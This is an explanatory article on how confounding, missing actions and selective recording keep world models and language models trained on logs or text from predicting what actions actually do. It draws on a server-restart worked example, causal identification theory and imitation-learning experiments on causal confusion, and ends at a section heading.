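# Confounding in world models learned from observational data and text

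## Observing an action and taking it

Confounding distorts recorded data when some factor influences both which action people take and what happens afterwards. The outcomes recorded after an action then partly reflect the reasons for taking it. In the standard example from medicine, doctors reserve a drastic treatment for their sickest patients, and many of those patients die, so the treatment looks dangerous in the hospital's records even if it isn't. Confounding also affects machine-learned models that predict what an action would do, because developers train most of them on records of actions that people and machines selected by their own criteria, or on written descriptions of such actions.

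The problem comes up whenever a person or program needs to predict the result of a proposed action. For example, an engineer may consider restarting a slow server, or a self-driving car's planning software may compare braking with holding its speed. A consequence predictor is a model that takes in the situation and the proposed action and forecasts what would follow. It may be a world model trained on logs or video, or a language model trained on text.

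"World model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. It is more useful here to define a world model narrowly, as a learned model that predicts the next state or outcome from the history and, usually, an action. The history, written H, is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present, and it need not contain the true state of the world. For example, a server may have a memory leak that no monitoring page displays.

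Some world models leave out the action. For example, developers can train a video predictor on internet clips, which don't record the commands or intentions behind the movements they show. Zhu notes that such a model averages over the behaviour in the clips. It can forecast what usually comes next, but it has no input for a proposed action.

When data include actions, the rule that produced them, written or not, is called the behaviour policy. It may be one driver's habits, a controller's code, or a mixture of many people's judgement. Data are observational when people or systems chose the actions for their own reasons, and interventional when someone assigned the actions independently of the state of the world, as in a randomised experiment.

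### Conditioning and intervening

Let A be the action and Y the outcome. P(Y | A=a) is how often Y follows in the recorded cases where action a occurs. P(Y | do(A=a)) is the probability of Y when someone sets the action to a from outside, regardless of what would normally have determined it. Anyone deciding whether to act needs the second probability. Conditioning both on the history H gives P(Y | H, A=a) and P(Y | H, do(A=a)).

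Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to the observation that came next in the data, so its target is P(Y | H, A=a). In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) says that interpreting such a predictor as interventional requires a separate causal argument.

A structural causal model makes the difference mechanical. In the definition that *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) uses, it consists of a graph and a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's parents in the graph, meaning its direct causes, and from an exogenous term that stands for influences outside the model. For a server the variables might be hidden trouble T, a restart A and an outage Y:

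- T = f_T(noise)
- A = f_A(T, noise)
- Y = f_Y(T, A, noise)

Trouble has arrows to both the restart and the outage, which makes it a confounder. An intervention replaces the equation for A with the chosen value and keeps the other equations. This removes every arrow into A from the graph, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains in its summary of the method. Conditioning on A keeps all three equations and selects the cases in which A came out as a, and that selection carries information about T.

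### A worked example: restarting a service

Suppose a service is in trouble 20% of the time. The logs do not record the trouble, but experienced engineers can often sense it. They restart the service with probability 0.9 when it is in trouble and 0.1 when it is not. When the service is in trouble, the probability of an outage is 0.8 without a restart and 0.4 with one. When it is not in trouble, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.02. A restart therefore halves the risk of an outage in either state.

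Over 10,000 moments at which an engineer has to decide, the expected counts come out as follows.

| State of the service | Action | Moments | Outages that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble | Restart | 1,800 | 720 |
| Trouble | No restart | 200 | 160 |
| No trouble | Restart | 800 | 16 |
| No trouble | No restart | 7,200 | 288 |

The logs have columns for restarts and outages but not for trouble. Adding the two restart rows gives 720 + 16 = 736 outages in 2,600 restarts, or 28.3%. The other two rows give 160 + 288 = 448 outages in 7,400 moments without a restart, or 6.1%. On this evidence, a restart makes an outage more than four times as likely.

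Now let someone fix the action from outside. If the engineers restart at all 10,000 moments, the 2,000 moments of trouble produce 2,000 × 0.4 = 800 outages and the 8,000 others produce 8,000 × 0.02 = 160. The total is 960, or 9.6%. If they never restart, the counts are 2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600 and 8,000 × 0.04 = 320, a total of 1,920, or 19.2%. The same four risks go into both calculations, and only the weights differ:

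P(Y | A=a) = Σ_t P(Y | A=a, T=t) × P(T=t | A=a)

P(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ_t P(Y | A=a, T=t) × P(T=t)

In the logs, the service was in trouble at 69% of restarts (1,800 of 2,600), compared with less than 3% of the moments without a restart (200 of 7,400). Restarting at every moment would leave the share of trouble at 20% (2,000 of 10,000), because a restart cannot change whether the service was already in trouble.

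The 28.3% figure is a sound forecast of what the logs contain. Someone who is only watching the engineers and sees them restart the service should expect an outage with that probability, since the restart is a sign of trouble. The forecast does harm when the company uses it to decide whether to restart the service. Under the engineers' own habits, 1,184 of the 10,000 moments end in an outage, or 11.8%. A manager who compares 28.3% with 6.1% and forbids restarts raises the outage rate to 19.2%.

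A longer log would not have helped the manager see the problem, because it would only give the same two percentages more precisely. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, describe the same problem for language-model agents that operate software services. A model can accurately fit the recorded sequence of payment updates and shipments and still predict the wrong shipment state once the agent itself changes the payment. Testing on held-out logs would not reveal the error either, because the same engineers produced those logs with the same knowledge of the trouble.

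Accuracy scores can also hide a related fault, causal confusion, in which a learned policy or model relies on a feature that accompanies the true cause but is not the cause. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) built a toy system of four interacting objects and three irrelevant variables. They gave the irrelevant variables a 0.95 correlation with the action during training, then reversed the correlation for the test. A model that had to route each action into a single variable picked an irrelevant one in every test case. The model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where the action entered the system. The system is tiny and artificial, so it is no guide to how common the fault is in large models, but it shows that a model can have low prediction error without representing what the action affects.

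### When the logs give the right answer

Three conditions together make P(Y | H, A=a) equal to P(Y | H, do(A=a)). Statisticians worked them out for medical and social data, and Yu states them for world models. The conditions refer to Y(a), the outcome that would occur under action a.

Consistency requires that whenever the recorded action is a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). It fails when one label covers several different actions. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, describes a man who gains 20 kilograms by exercising less and dies of a heart attack, but who would have lived had he gained the same weight by eating more. "Gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has no single outcome for him. The label "restart" has the same problem if some engineers reload one process and others cut the power.

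Exchangeability holds when, given the recorded history, the choice of action carries no further information about what each action would lead to, or Y(a) is independent of A given H. The restart logs violate it because a decision to restart is evidence of trouble that the history omits. If the company had also logged the trouble, an analyst could compute each action's outage rate with and without trouble, then average the two rates with weights of 20% and 80%. This procedure, called standardisation, would recover 9.6% and 19.2% exactly.

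Hernán and Robins give a small example with the same structure, in which 13 of 20 patients received a heart transplant. Seven of those 13 died, compared with 3 of the other 7, so the operation looks harmful. But 69% of the transplant patients were in critical condition, compared with 43% of the rest. In both groups, two thirds of the critical patients and a quarter of the others died. If condition was the only relevant difference between the groups, the transplant had no effect on average.

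The assumption of exchangeability is the weak point of every such analysis, because no amount of data can confirm it. Confirming it would require knowing how the patients who did not receive a transplant would have fared with one, which nobody observed. *Causal Inference* gives the example that doctors might, unknown to the investigators, prefer to operate on non-smokers. Recording smoking would address that problem, but there could be other unrecorded differences. For world models, the plausibility of the assumption depends largely on where the data come from. If a program chose the actions and the log holds everything the program took as input, exchangeability follows from how the data were generated. The assumption is much less plausible when a human driver or engineer chose the actions, because people see and remember more than any log contains.

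Positivity, also called overlap or support, requires the behaviour policy to have had a nonzero probability of taking every action of interest in every situation of interest. If the engineers had restarted the troubled service every time instead of nine times in ten, the 200 moments in the table's second row would not exist, and the data would contain no evidence about what happens when nobody restarts a troubled service. An analyst can sometimes check this condition by looking for empty cells. The check is harder for a world model whose history is a stretch of video or a long document, because almost no history occurs twice and the model has to rely on evidence from similar situations.

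The effect of an action is identified when the data and stated assumptions together allow only one answer for it. Without the trouble column, the restart logs do not identify the effect of a restart. They fit the story above, but they fit equally well a world with no hidden trouble in which restarts cause outages 28.3% of the time. Deciding between the two requires knowledge from outside the logs, which a randomised experiment would supply. If a coin flip had decided each restart, trouble would have been equally common among restarted and untouched services, and simple counting would have given outage rates of about 9.6% and 19.2%, respectively.

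### Questions about a single case

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, sorts causal questions into a hierarchy. Association concerns what tends to go with what, such as how often outages follow restarts in the logs. Intervention concerns what an action would bring about, such as how often outages would occur if the engineers restarted the service. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had the action been different. For example, if the engineers restarted the service last Tuesday and it went down anyway, would it have gone down if they had left it alone? Counterfactual questions are typically about something that has already happened, while interventional questions are typically about the future.

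Developers of driving models often claim that their systems answer counterfactual questions. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual procedure answers a different question. In their example, a car approaches an intersection and, a moment later, a red car emerges from a side street. The counterfactual question is what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual procedure gives the model the footage from before the red car appeared, along with the new trajectory. The model then generates a plausible video, but the red car may not appear in it.

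Answering a counterfactual question properly takes three steps. The first, abduction, infers the state of the world in that episode from everything on record, including what happened after the decision. The second replaces the action, and the third, prediction, runs the same world forward. Zhang and colleagues add that even the usual forecast answers the interventional question only under exchangeability, meaning that the logged action carries no information about the world beyond what the history already provides.

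Experiments measure the effects of interventions, but these effects are not enough to settle counterfactuals, such as whether a service that failed after a restart would have failed without one. For example, randomised trials might establish that troubled services fail 40% of the time after a restart and 80% of the time without one. If restarts never do harm, every troubled service that failed after a restart would have failed anyway. But the trial results would be the same if, of every 100 troubled services, 20 fail either way, 60 fail only if left alone and 20 fail only if restarted. In that case, half of the failures after a restart would not have happened without it. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, gives an example of two models that have identical outcome distributions for each action. Switching actions never changes the outcome in one model but reverses its sign in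 the other.

This limit doesn't apply to a simulator, because its operator can save the complete state and run it twice. Resani and Shi do this to measure the exact difference an action makes from a given starting point, and Zhang and colleagues replay the same simulated traffic under a second trajectory. On real roads and servers, each situation can be run only once. Someone choosing between proposed actions needs only the interventional probabilities, but counterfactuals matter for accident inquiries and liability.

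### What text contains

Zhu observes that training on text exposes a language model to extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Much of this is observational data in prose. "We restarted the cache and the site went down twenty minutes later" records an action that somebody chose, and a model that learns which sentences tend to follow which can inherit the confounding in the events. Unlike a log with two columns, though, prose often includes the writer's reasons. An incident report that mentions rising memory use before the restart records the confounder, although the writer may have worked out that reason only afterwards.

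Text also contains causal claims. A manual may state that a restart clears leaked memory, and a forum post that restarts make things worse. Such claims state the effect of an intervention directly, so it need not be inferred from a sequence of events. They are only as reliable as their writers' grounds for making them, and the forum post may rest on the same reasoning that misled the manager. Finally, text includes reports of experiments, in which investigators assigned the actions and recorded the results. A reported result from a randomised trial is a second-hand statement of P(Y | do(A=a)) for the people and conditions in that trial. A language model that has never acted may therefore have interventional findings in its training data, and may be able to answer some interventional questions even though most text is observational. Whether a given model draws on the trial or the forum post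 when it makes a forecast is an empirical question.

### Four faults that produce a wrong forecast

A consequence predictor can be wrong for largely unrelated reasons that call for different remedies. Confounding occurs when something absent from the history, such as the hidden trouble, influences both the action and the outcome, so that the model attributes the trouble's effects to the restart. Actions are missing when the behaviour policy never or hardly ever took them in the situations of interest. The data then contain few or no outcomes to learn from, and the resulting model may ignore the action it receives and predict whatever usually happens, as *AnyGoal* (2026) describes. Selective recording means that an event's chance of entering the data depends on what the event was, as when engineers write up only the restarts that preceded an outage. In text it appears as reporting bias, the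 gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Ordinary prediction error occurs when the data do determine the right answer but the model misses it because of too few examples, too little capacity or imperfect training. This error can build up over a rollout, a prediction over many steps in which each predicted state becomes the next input.

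## What can be proved about learning effects from observation

The restart logs are consistent both with restarts preventing outages and with restarts causing them. Proofs can show that this ambiguity is not just the result of a contrived example, because they hold for every learning method and any amount of data. They also establish when passive records are enough to learn effects, which is equally important for building a consequence predictor.

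### Different worlds, identical records

Yu proves the basic negative result with two pairs of small worlds. Each world has one action A and one outcome Y, both either 0 or 1, and the learner has no other information. A demonstrator, the person or program whose behaviour the learner records, chooses A.

In one pair, the demonstrator never takes action 1.

| World | Records | Outcome when someone sets A=0 | Outcome when someone sets A=1 |
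|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 does nothing | A=0, Y=0 every time | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 works | A=0, Y=0 every time | 0 | 1 |

In the other pair, the demonstrator sees a signal Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and always sets its action A equal to Z, so it takes both actions equally often. The learner never sees Z. The outcome equals A in one world and Z in the other.

| World | P(A=0, Y=0) in the records | P(A=1, Y=1) in the records | P(Y=1) when someone sets A=0 | P(Y=1) when someone sets A=1 |
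|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies the action | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y copies the signal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The never-taken action violates positivity, and the hidden signal causes confounding. In both cases, any dataset has the same probability in the two worlds, so collecting more records cannot help tell them apart. A larger network with a lower loss only comes closer to the distribution that the worlds share. Yu concludes that greater capacity cannot make up for missing interventions or unrecorded confounders.

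Adding Z to the log would not help the learner here. The demonstrator always follows the signal, so no record with Z=1 contains action 0, and the learner would have no data on that action in place of the confounding. Now suppose the demonstrator follows the signal only 90% of the time and the outcome copies the signal. A and Y then match in 90% of records, as they would in a world with no signal where the outcome matches the action 90% of the time. The learner still cannot distinguish these two worlds unless the log includes Z, in which case it could use the records where the demonstrator went against the signal.

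Yu also calculates how much reward a learner can lose because of this ignorance. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A learner who sees only the records must take action 1 with the same probability p in both worlds. Its regret, the shortfall from the best available reward, is (1−p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second. The larger of the two is at least 1/4, whatever p is. A learner that imitates the demonstrator has p=0, so its regret in the first world is 1/2.

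Because the payoffs are certain, a single trial of action 1 reveals its payoff and brings the regret to zero. Another trial of action 0 would teach the learner nothing, since its result is the same in each world. With the hidden signal, setting A=1 and getting Y=0 rules out the world in which the outcome copies the action, but getting Y=1 only doubles the odds in favour of that world. Ten such results in a row would multiply the odds by 1,024.

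### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that worlds like Yu's are the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three layers of Pearl's hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Given a true structural causal model, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all questions in the lower layer also agrees with it on all questions in the higher layer. They prove that the layers almost never collapse, so data from one layer almost always leave some question in the next layer open.

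"Almost" has a technical meaning here. In the formal statement that *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) reproduces, the set of models for which a layer collapses has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. A line across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it. The models for which a layer collapses occupy a similarly thin part of the space of all models.

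This is a statement about the mathematical space of causal models, and real systems are not drawn at random from that space. People often build systems with special structure, but that structure helps an analyst only if the analyst knows about it. For example, a confounded process could produce the same table of actions and outcomes as a randomised trial. Investigators can interpret the trial's table causally because they know the actions were assigned at random. The theorem also concerns whole layers, so assumptions can still determine one particular effect while leaving others open.

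Ibeling and Icard (2021) note in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that if the analyst rules out no model in advance, observational data alone can never single out a model or fully determine the effects of interventions. Their own theorem measures smallness by topology instead of volume, which gives it a useful link to statistics. They derive from it that data could never verify an assumption strong enough to take an analyst, in general, from experimental results to counterfactuals. Knowing the time order of the variables does not remove the difficulty, since the action comes before the outcome in all of Yu's worlds too.

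Bareinboim and colleagues point out that extra computing power does not help either, quoting an old adage in the field, "no causes-in, no causes-out". *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information the answers to interventional questions contain beyond the answers to observational ones. The paper offers this gap as one reason why training a model to predict need not teach it to answer interventional questions, although its result concerns worst-case families of models.

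The theorem applies to a model that has only a record of what people did and what followed. A language model's training text also includes trial reports and manuals, which contain causal information, so none of this proves that a language model must fail at causal questions.

### How much the records rule out

Records that fail to determine an effect can still exclude some values. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, worked out how much they exclude when the analyst assumes nothing about why people chose their actions. The derivation splits the cases by what people actually did, as the blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) sets out. For the restart example, let Y(r) be 1 if an outage would follow a restart and 0 otherwise. Then:

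P(Y(r)=1) = P(Y(r)=1 | restart) × P(restart) + P(Y(r)=1 | no restart) × P(no restart)

The logs supply three of the four terms on the right. Engineers restarted the service at 26% of moments, outages followed 28.3% of those restarts, and the engineers did not restart the service at the other 74% of moments. The fourth term is the outage rate if they had restarted it at those other moments. Nobody observed this rate, but it is a probability, so it must lie between 0 and 1.

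Under a policy of constant restarts, if none of the 7,400 untouched moments would have ended in an outage, the only outages would be the 736 in the log, or 7.4% of 10,000 moments. If all of them would have, the total would be 8,136, or 81.4%. Under a policy of no restarts, the minimum is the 448 outages that followed inaction, or 4.5%. If all 2,600 restarted moments would also have ended in an outage without the restart, the total would be 3,048, or 30.5%.

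| Policy | Lowest possible outage rate | Highest possible outage rate | True rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restart | 7.4% | 81.4% | 9.6% |
| Never restart | 4.5% | 30.5% | 19.2% |

Always restarting could therefore lower the outage rate by as much as 23.1 percentage points or raise it by as much as 76.9, compared with never restarting. This range is 100 points wide, half the width of the range without any data, which runs from −100 to +100. Without further assumptions, the range for a yes-or-no outcome and two actions always has this width and always includes zero, so it is never possible to tell from the logs whether a restart helps or harms.

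The width of each policy's range equals the share of cases in which people did something else. Longer logs make the endpoints more precise but don't narrow the range. This is a problem for consequence predictors because the range is widest for actions people seldom take, and those are the actions they are most likely to want a forecast for. If the engineers had restarted the service at only 1% of moments, the range for constant restarts would be 99 percentage points wide.

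Assumptions can narrow the ranges greatly. Suppose the engineers are sure that a restart never causes an outage. Then the moments without a restart that passed without an outage would also have passed without one after a restart. The highest possible outage rate under constant restarts falls from 81.4% to 11.8%, the overall rate in the logs, and 11.8% also becomes the lowest possible rate under no restarts. Both true values still lie within their ranges. But the conclusion that restarts do no harm on average comes from the engineers' assumption, and the logs only limit how large the benefit could be.

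### When observation is enough

The most useful positive result applies when the records contain everything that influenced the choice of action. In that case, among cases with the same history, those in which someone took the action do not differ systematically from the rest, so their average outcome is what the action would produce on average across all cases with that history. A predictive model can learn these effects from the records, and averaging them over all histories gives the effect for the whole population.

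Statisticians call this adjustment, and standardising the restart figures by trouble was one example. Analysts should not adjust for every variable available. Memory use five minutes after a restart is partly a result of the restart, so holding it fixed would hide some of the benefit. Adjustment is also reliable only where the records contain the action. Yu warns that a planner optimising against a learned model may choose actions the demonstrator never took, or reach situations the demonstrator never encountered, and that the model's forecasts in those cases are extrapolations.

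*WhatIf* proves that the records need not describe the complete state of the world, though people sometimes read the condition as requiring this. It considers a robot arm that pushes and grasps objects whose mass and friction affect the outcome but are not measured by any sensor. If the controller chose each push using only the recorded history and independent randomness, its choice carries no further information about these hidden properties. In the proof, the observational and interventional predictions are both averages over the hidden physics, so they can differ only in their weights. The observational weights are the probabilities of each hidden state given the history and the action, while the interventional weights are the probabilities given the history alone. Since the action adds no information, the weights are equal and so are the predictions.

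The restart example illustrates this if a program replaces the engineers. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of moments of trouble and 10% of other moments, and the logs record the alarm but still not the trouble. The program restarts the service with probability 0.9 when the alarm sounds and 0.1 when it is silent. The alarm sounds at 2,600 of 10,000 moments. Among these, the outage rate is 28.3% with a restart and 56.6% without one. At the silent moments, the rates are 3.0% and 6.1%. Averaging with weights of 26% and 74% gives an outage rate of 9.6% for always restarting and 19.2% for never restarting, which are the true values. This works even though nobody recorded the trouble and the alarm is often wrong, because the program's decisions used no information missing from the logs.

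Partial observability therefore causes confounding only when unrecorded information reaches whoever chooses the action. This could easily happen if a person operated the robot by remote control and felt resistance through the handle while the log contained only the video. For such cases, *WhatIf* lists several remedies, including random exploration and recording the operator's additional information. The paper proposes simulation experiments to test its model but reports no results from them, so its only support for this claim about confounding is the proof.

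Analysts can recover some effects even when a confounder is hidden. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, reviews mathematical tools for inferring effects. One of the best known is front-door adjustment, which uses a recorded step between the action and the outcome. Suppose restarts affect outages only by freeing memory, and the logs record free memory. An analyst can estimate how restarts change free memory, then how free memory changes outages among moments with the same restart decision, and combine the two estimates. The method requires that hidden trouble influence free memory only through the decision to restart. On a real server, the trouble might well be a memory leak, which reduces free memory directly, so the method would fail.

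An instrument is something that changes which action people take, affects the outcome only through that action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. A randomly assigned shift rota could be an instrument if some engineers are quicker to restart than others but are otherwise equally good at preventing outages. Each shift gives its own Manski range for the outage rate if engineers always restarted, and the true rate must lie where all the ranges overlap. Shifts whose engineers restart most often give the narrowest ranges, and an engineer who restarted every time would give a single value. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* compares Manski's instrument-based ranges with those that the economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil derived from stronger assumptions about how people choose.

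Assumptions about the form of the equations can be even more powerful. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that if a model has linear equations, noise that does not follow a bell curve and no hidden common causes, observational data alone are enough to learn it. *The Causal Description Gap* credits Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl with complete algorithms for identifying effects when an analyst can draw the causal graph, including where hidden confounders may lie. But nobody has such a graph for the data when a model is trained on video or the web.

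### Do capable agents need causal models?

Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers seem to support the more optimistic view that passive data may be enough to learn how the world works. The argument is that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how the world works, and developers train capable agents largely on passive data.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known payoff. Someone then intervenes on the environment's variables, and the agent knows what the intervention was but cannot retrain. If the agent still chooses optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. This holds for all environments except a set of measure zero. If the agent has small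 regret instead, its choices determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

If an agent makes the right decisions under enough interventions, its decisions reveal what those interventions do. The proof recovers these effects from the points at which the agent switches its decision. For example, suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether an outage will happen. In a proportion q of cases, someone causes an outage deliberately, and in the rest someone restarts the service. If an outage follows a restart with probability 0.096, the overall probability of an outage is q + (1−q) × 0.096. A perfect agent switches its bet when this reaches one half, at a q of about 0.447. An investigator who finds the switching point can work backwards to 9.6%, the effect of a restart, without ever observing a server.

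Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the changes to the environment and vary the goals. Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other. It must achieve sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1−δ times the best possible. The investigators give it either-or goals, and its first move reveals which option it treats as more achievable. From such choices they can recover P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

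√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that is perfect at sequences of 51 sub-goals determines P to within 0.1. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate would need to handle sequences of 201 sub-goals for the same guarantee. The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not encode anything about the transition probabilities.

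Neither theorem contradicts the impossibility results, because they start from different information.

| | Yu; Bareinboim and colleagues | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Passive records | Good decisions under a very wide range of interventions | Good performance on many long goals |
| Variables hidden from the agent or learner | Allowed | Allowed | None |
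| Agent's action changes the environment | Allowed | No | Yes |
| Result | Some effects remain open | The agent's choices encode a causal model | The agent's choices encode transition probabilities |

The impossibility results concern what a learner can get from its data. The DeepMind theorems assume that an agent already has a certain ability and show what it must have learned, by whatever means, to have it. Together, these results imply that if passive records do not determine the relevant effects, training on those records alone cannot guarantee an agent with that ability. Richens and Everitt likewise note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. In Yu's payoff example, an agent must know the payoff of action 1 to do well in both worlds, but the records don't contain that information.

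The premises also limit how far the theorems apply to consequence predictors. Richens and Everitt exclude decisions that affect the environment, such as restarting a server, though they expect the result to extend to them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that affect the payoff through the environment. The 2025 theorem allows actions to have effects but assumes that the agent sees the full state, which rules out hidden confounders, the case that matters most here.

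The experiment in the 2025 paper has the same limitation. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. This suggests that the recovery method can work even when agents are much better at some goals than others. But the training data were interventional, because they came from a policy that chose actions at random in a fully visible environment. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that agents can learn effects from confounded records.

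### From possible confounding to actual confounding

Impossibility proofs show that other worlds would produce the same data, but not how plausible those worlds are. At the top of Manski's range for constant restarts, every restart that the engineers decided against would have caused an outage, which no engineer would believe. Yu's lower bound of 1/4 on regret is likewise a worst case over two invented worlds, and the causal hierarchy theorem would hold even if the worlds that fit the data differed by a thousandth of a percentage point.

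Mathematics can, however, show how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association. Suppose restarts had no effect, and a hidden yes-or-no factor produced the whole difference between the outage rates of 28.3% and 6.1%. Because the first rate is 4.7 times the second, the factor would have to be at least 4.7 times as common at restarts as at other moments. In the example, trouble is about 26 times as common at restarts, which easily exceeds that minimum. For driving logs, incident reports or web text, the corresponding figure cannot be derived mathematically, because it depends on what the people who acted knew and what the records left out.

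## Imitation experiments in which policies learn the wrong cause

It is hard to measure how much the drivers and engineers in real logs knew that the logs omit, but in small imitation learning experiments, researchers can control what the expert and the learner each see. A developer records an expert doing a task and trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on the recordings. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the available observations. The policy then acts alone, so a mistake about why the expert acted shows up as crashes or lost games.

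### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard. The other sees only the road, and it drives better despite having less information. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and because braking lasts for many frames, the light in one frame reliably predicts braking in the next. The first network therefore learns to brake only when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian in the road.

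De Haan and colleagues used five standard tasks to test whether real training produces this fault. In MountainCar, the policy drives an underpowered car up a hill, and in Hopper, it makes a simulated one-legged robot hop. The other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same architecture and demonstrations, but gave only one of them the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this action was an extra number at an unmarked position in the input, where the other policy received random noise. In the games, it was a symbol on the screen, and the other policy received the unaltered images.

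Policies trained with and without the previous action as an input both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without it approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower held-out error but also the lower score.

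The researchers deliberately added the misleading input in these tasks. But de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which the extra input was ordinary information about the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
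| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but the policy that predicted the recordings less well drove better on all three measures. The comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse.

### Copying the previous action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) identify the expert's previous action as a likely wrong cause for a policy to learn. For example, a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off on green might contain 100 decisions, with only one switch from brake to throttle. A policy that repeats the previous action would be right 99 times on this recording, but when driving the car itself, it would keep braking after the light turned green.

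Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that a policy is just repeating the previous action, because the history at every frame contains the expert's last action, and repeating it is nearly always correct. If the policy wrongly stays stopped when a light turns green, this counts as only one error in the recording, because the next frame's history shows the expert moving. When the policy is driving, the history contains its own last action, so it stays stopped indefinitely.

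Wen and colleagues expected a cloned policy to copy the expert's previous action wherever the expert's successive actions are similar and the observations reveal the last one. They tested this on six simulated robots, hiding velocities and giving each policy two successive observations. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was. Some policies for a running robot never started moving.

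Their remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the expert's next action, so the policy is trained to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide. In Hopper, this raised the error on held-out demonstrations from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. Selecting policies by held-out error would therefore have kept the one with the lower reward. A fuller version of the method reached a reward of 1,086, still well short of the expert's 1,780.

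Removing the history would not have been a good alternative, because two observations reveal velocities that one does not. Ordinary cloning did better with two observations than with one in five of the six tasks. The remedy depends on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet on tasks with camera images.

Background colour can also mislead a policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a physical robot must pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each movement usually occurred against a particular background colour. The researchers tested the robot against the colour that went with horizontal pulling. They traced failures to horizontal pulls with that background and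 achieved 84% success by rebalancing the demonstrations.

### Finding the cause by intervening

The recordings alone may not show which input to ignore. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.65. Given the preceding state and action, each input added less than 0.03 bits, so a standard statistical test would have identified none of them as a cause. The test fails because the car's present state follows almost entirely from the previous step, which makes the true causes seem redundant.

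De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off. Hopper has 14 inputs, which gives 16,384 subsets. They then ran the policy with different subsets and recorded only the total reward from each episode. They used linear regression to estimate how much each input contributed to the reward, then favoured the more promising subsets in the next episodes. After tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper, the procedure had identified the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost performance. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match it in Hopper.

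When an expert is available, the researchers can instead ask what the expert would do in the states where the subsets lead to the most different actions. This helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. The games required a separate network to compress each image into 30 to 50 numbers, because switching off single pixels would not remove the symbol. The method works best when each number represents one feature of the scene. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

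### When a model's own action becomes evidence

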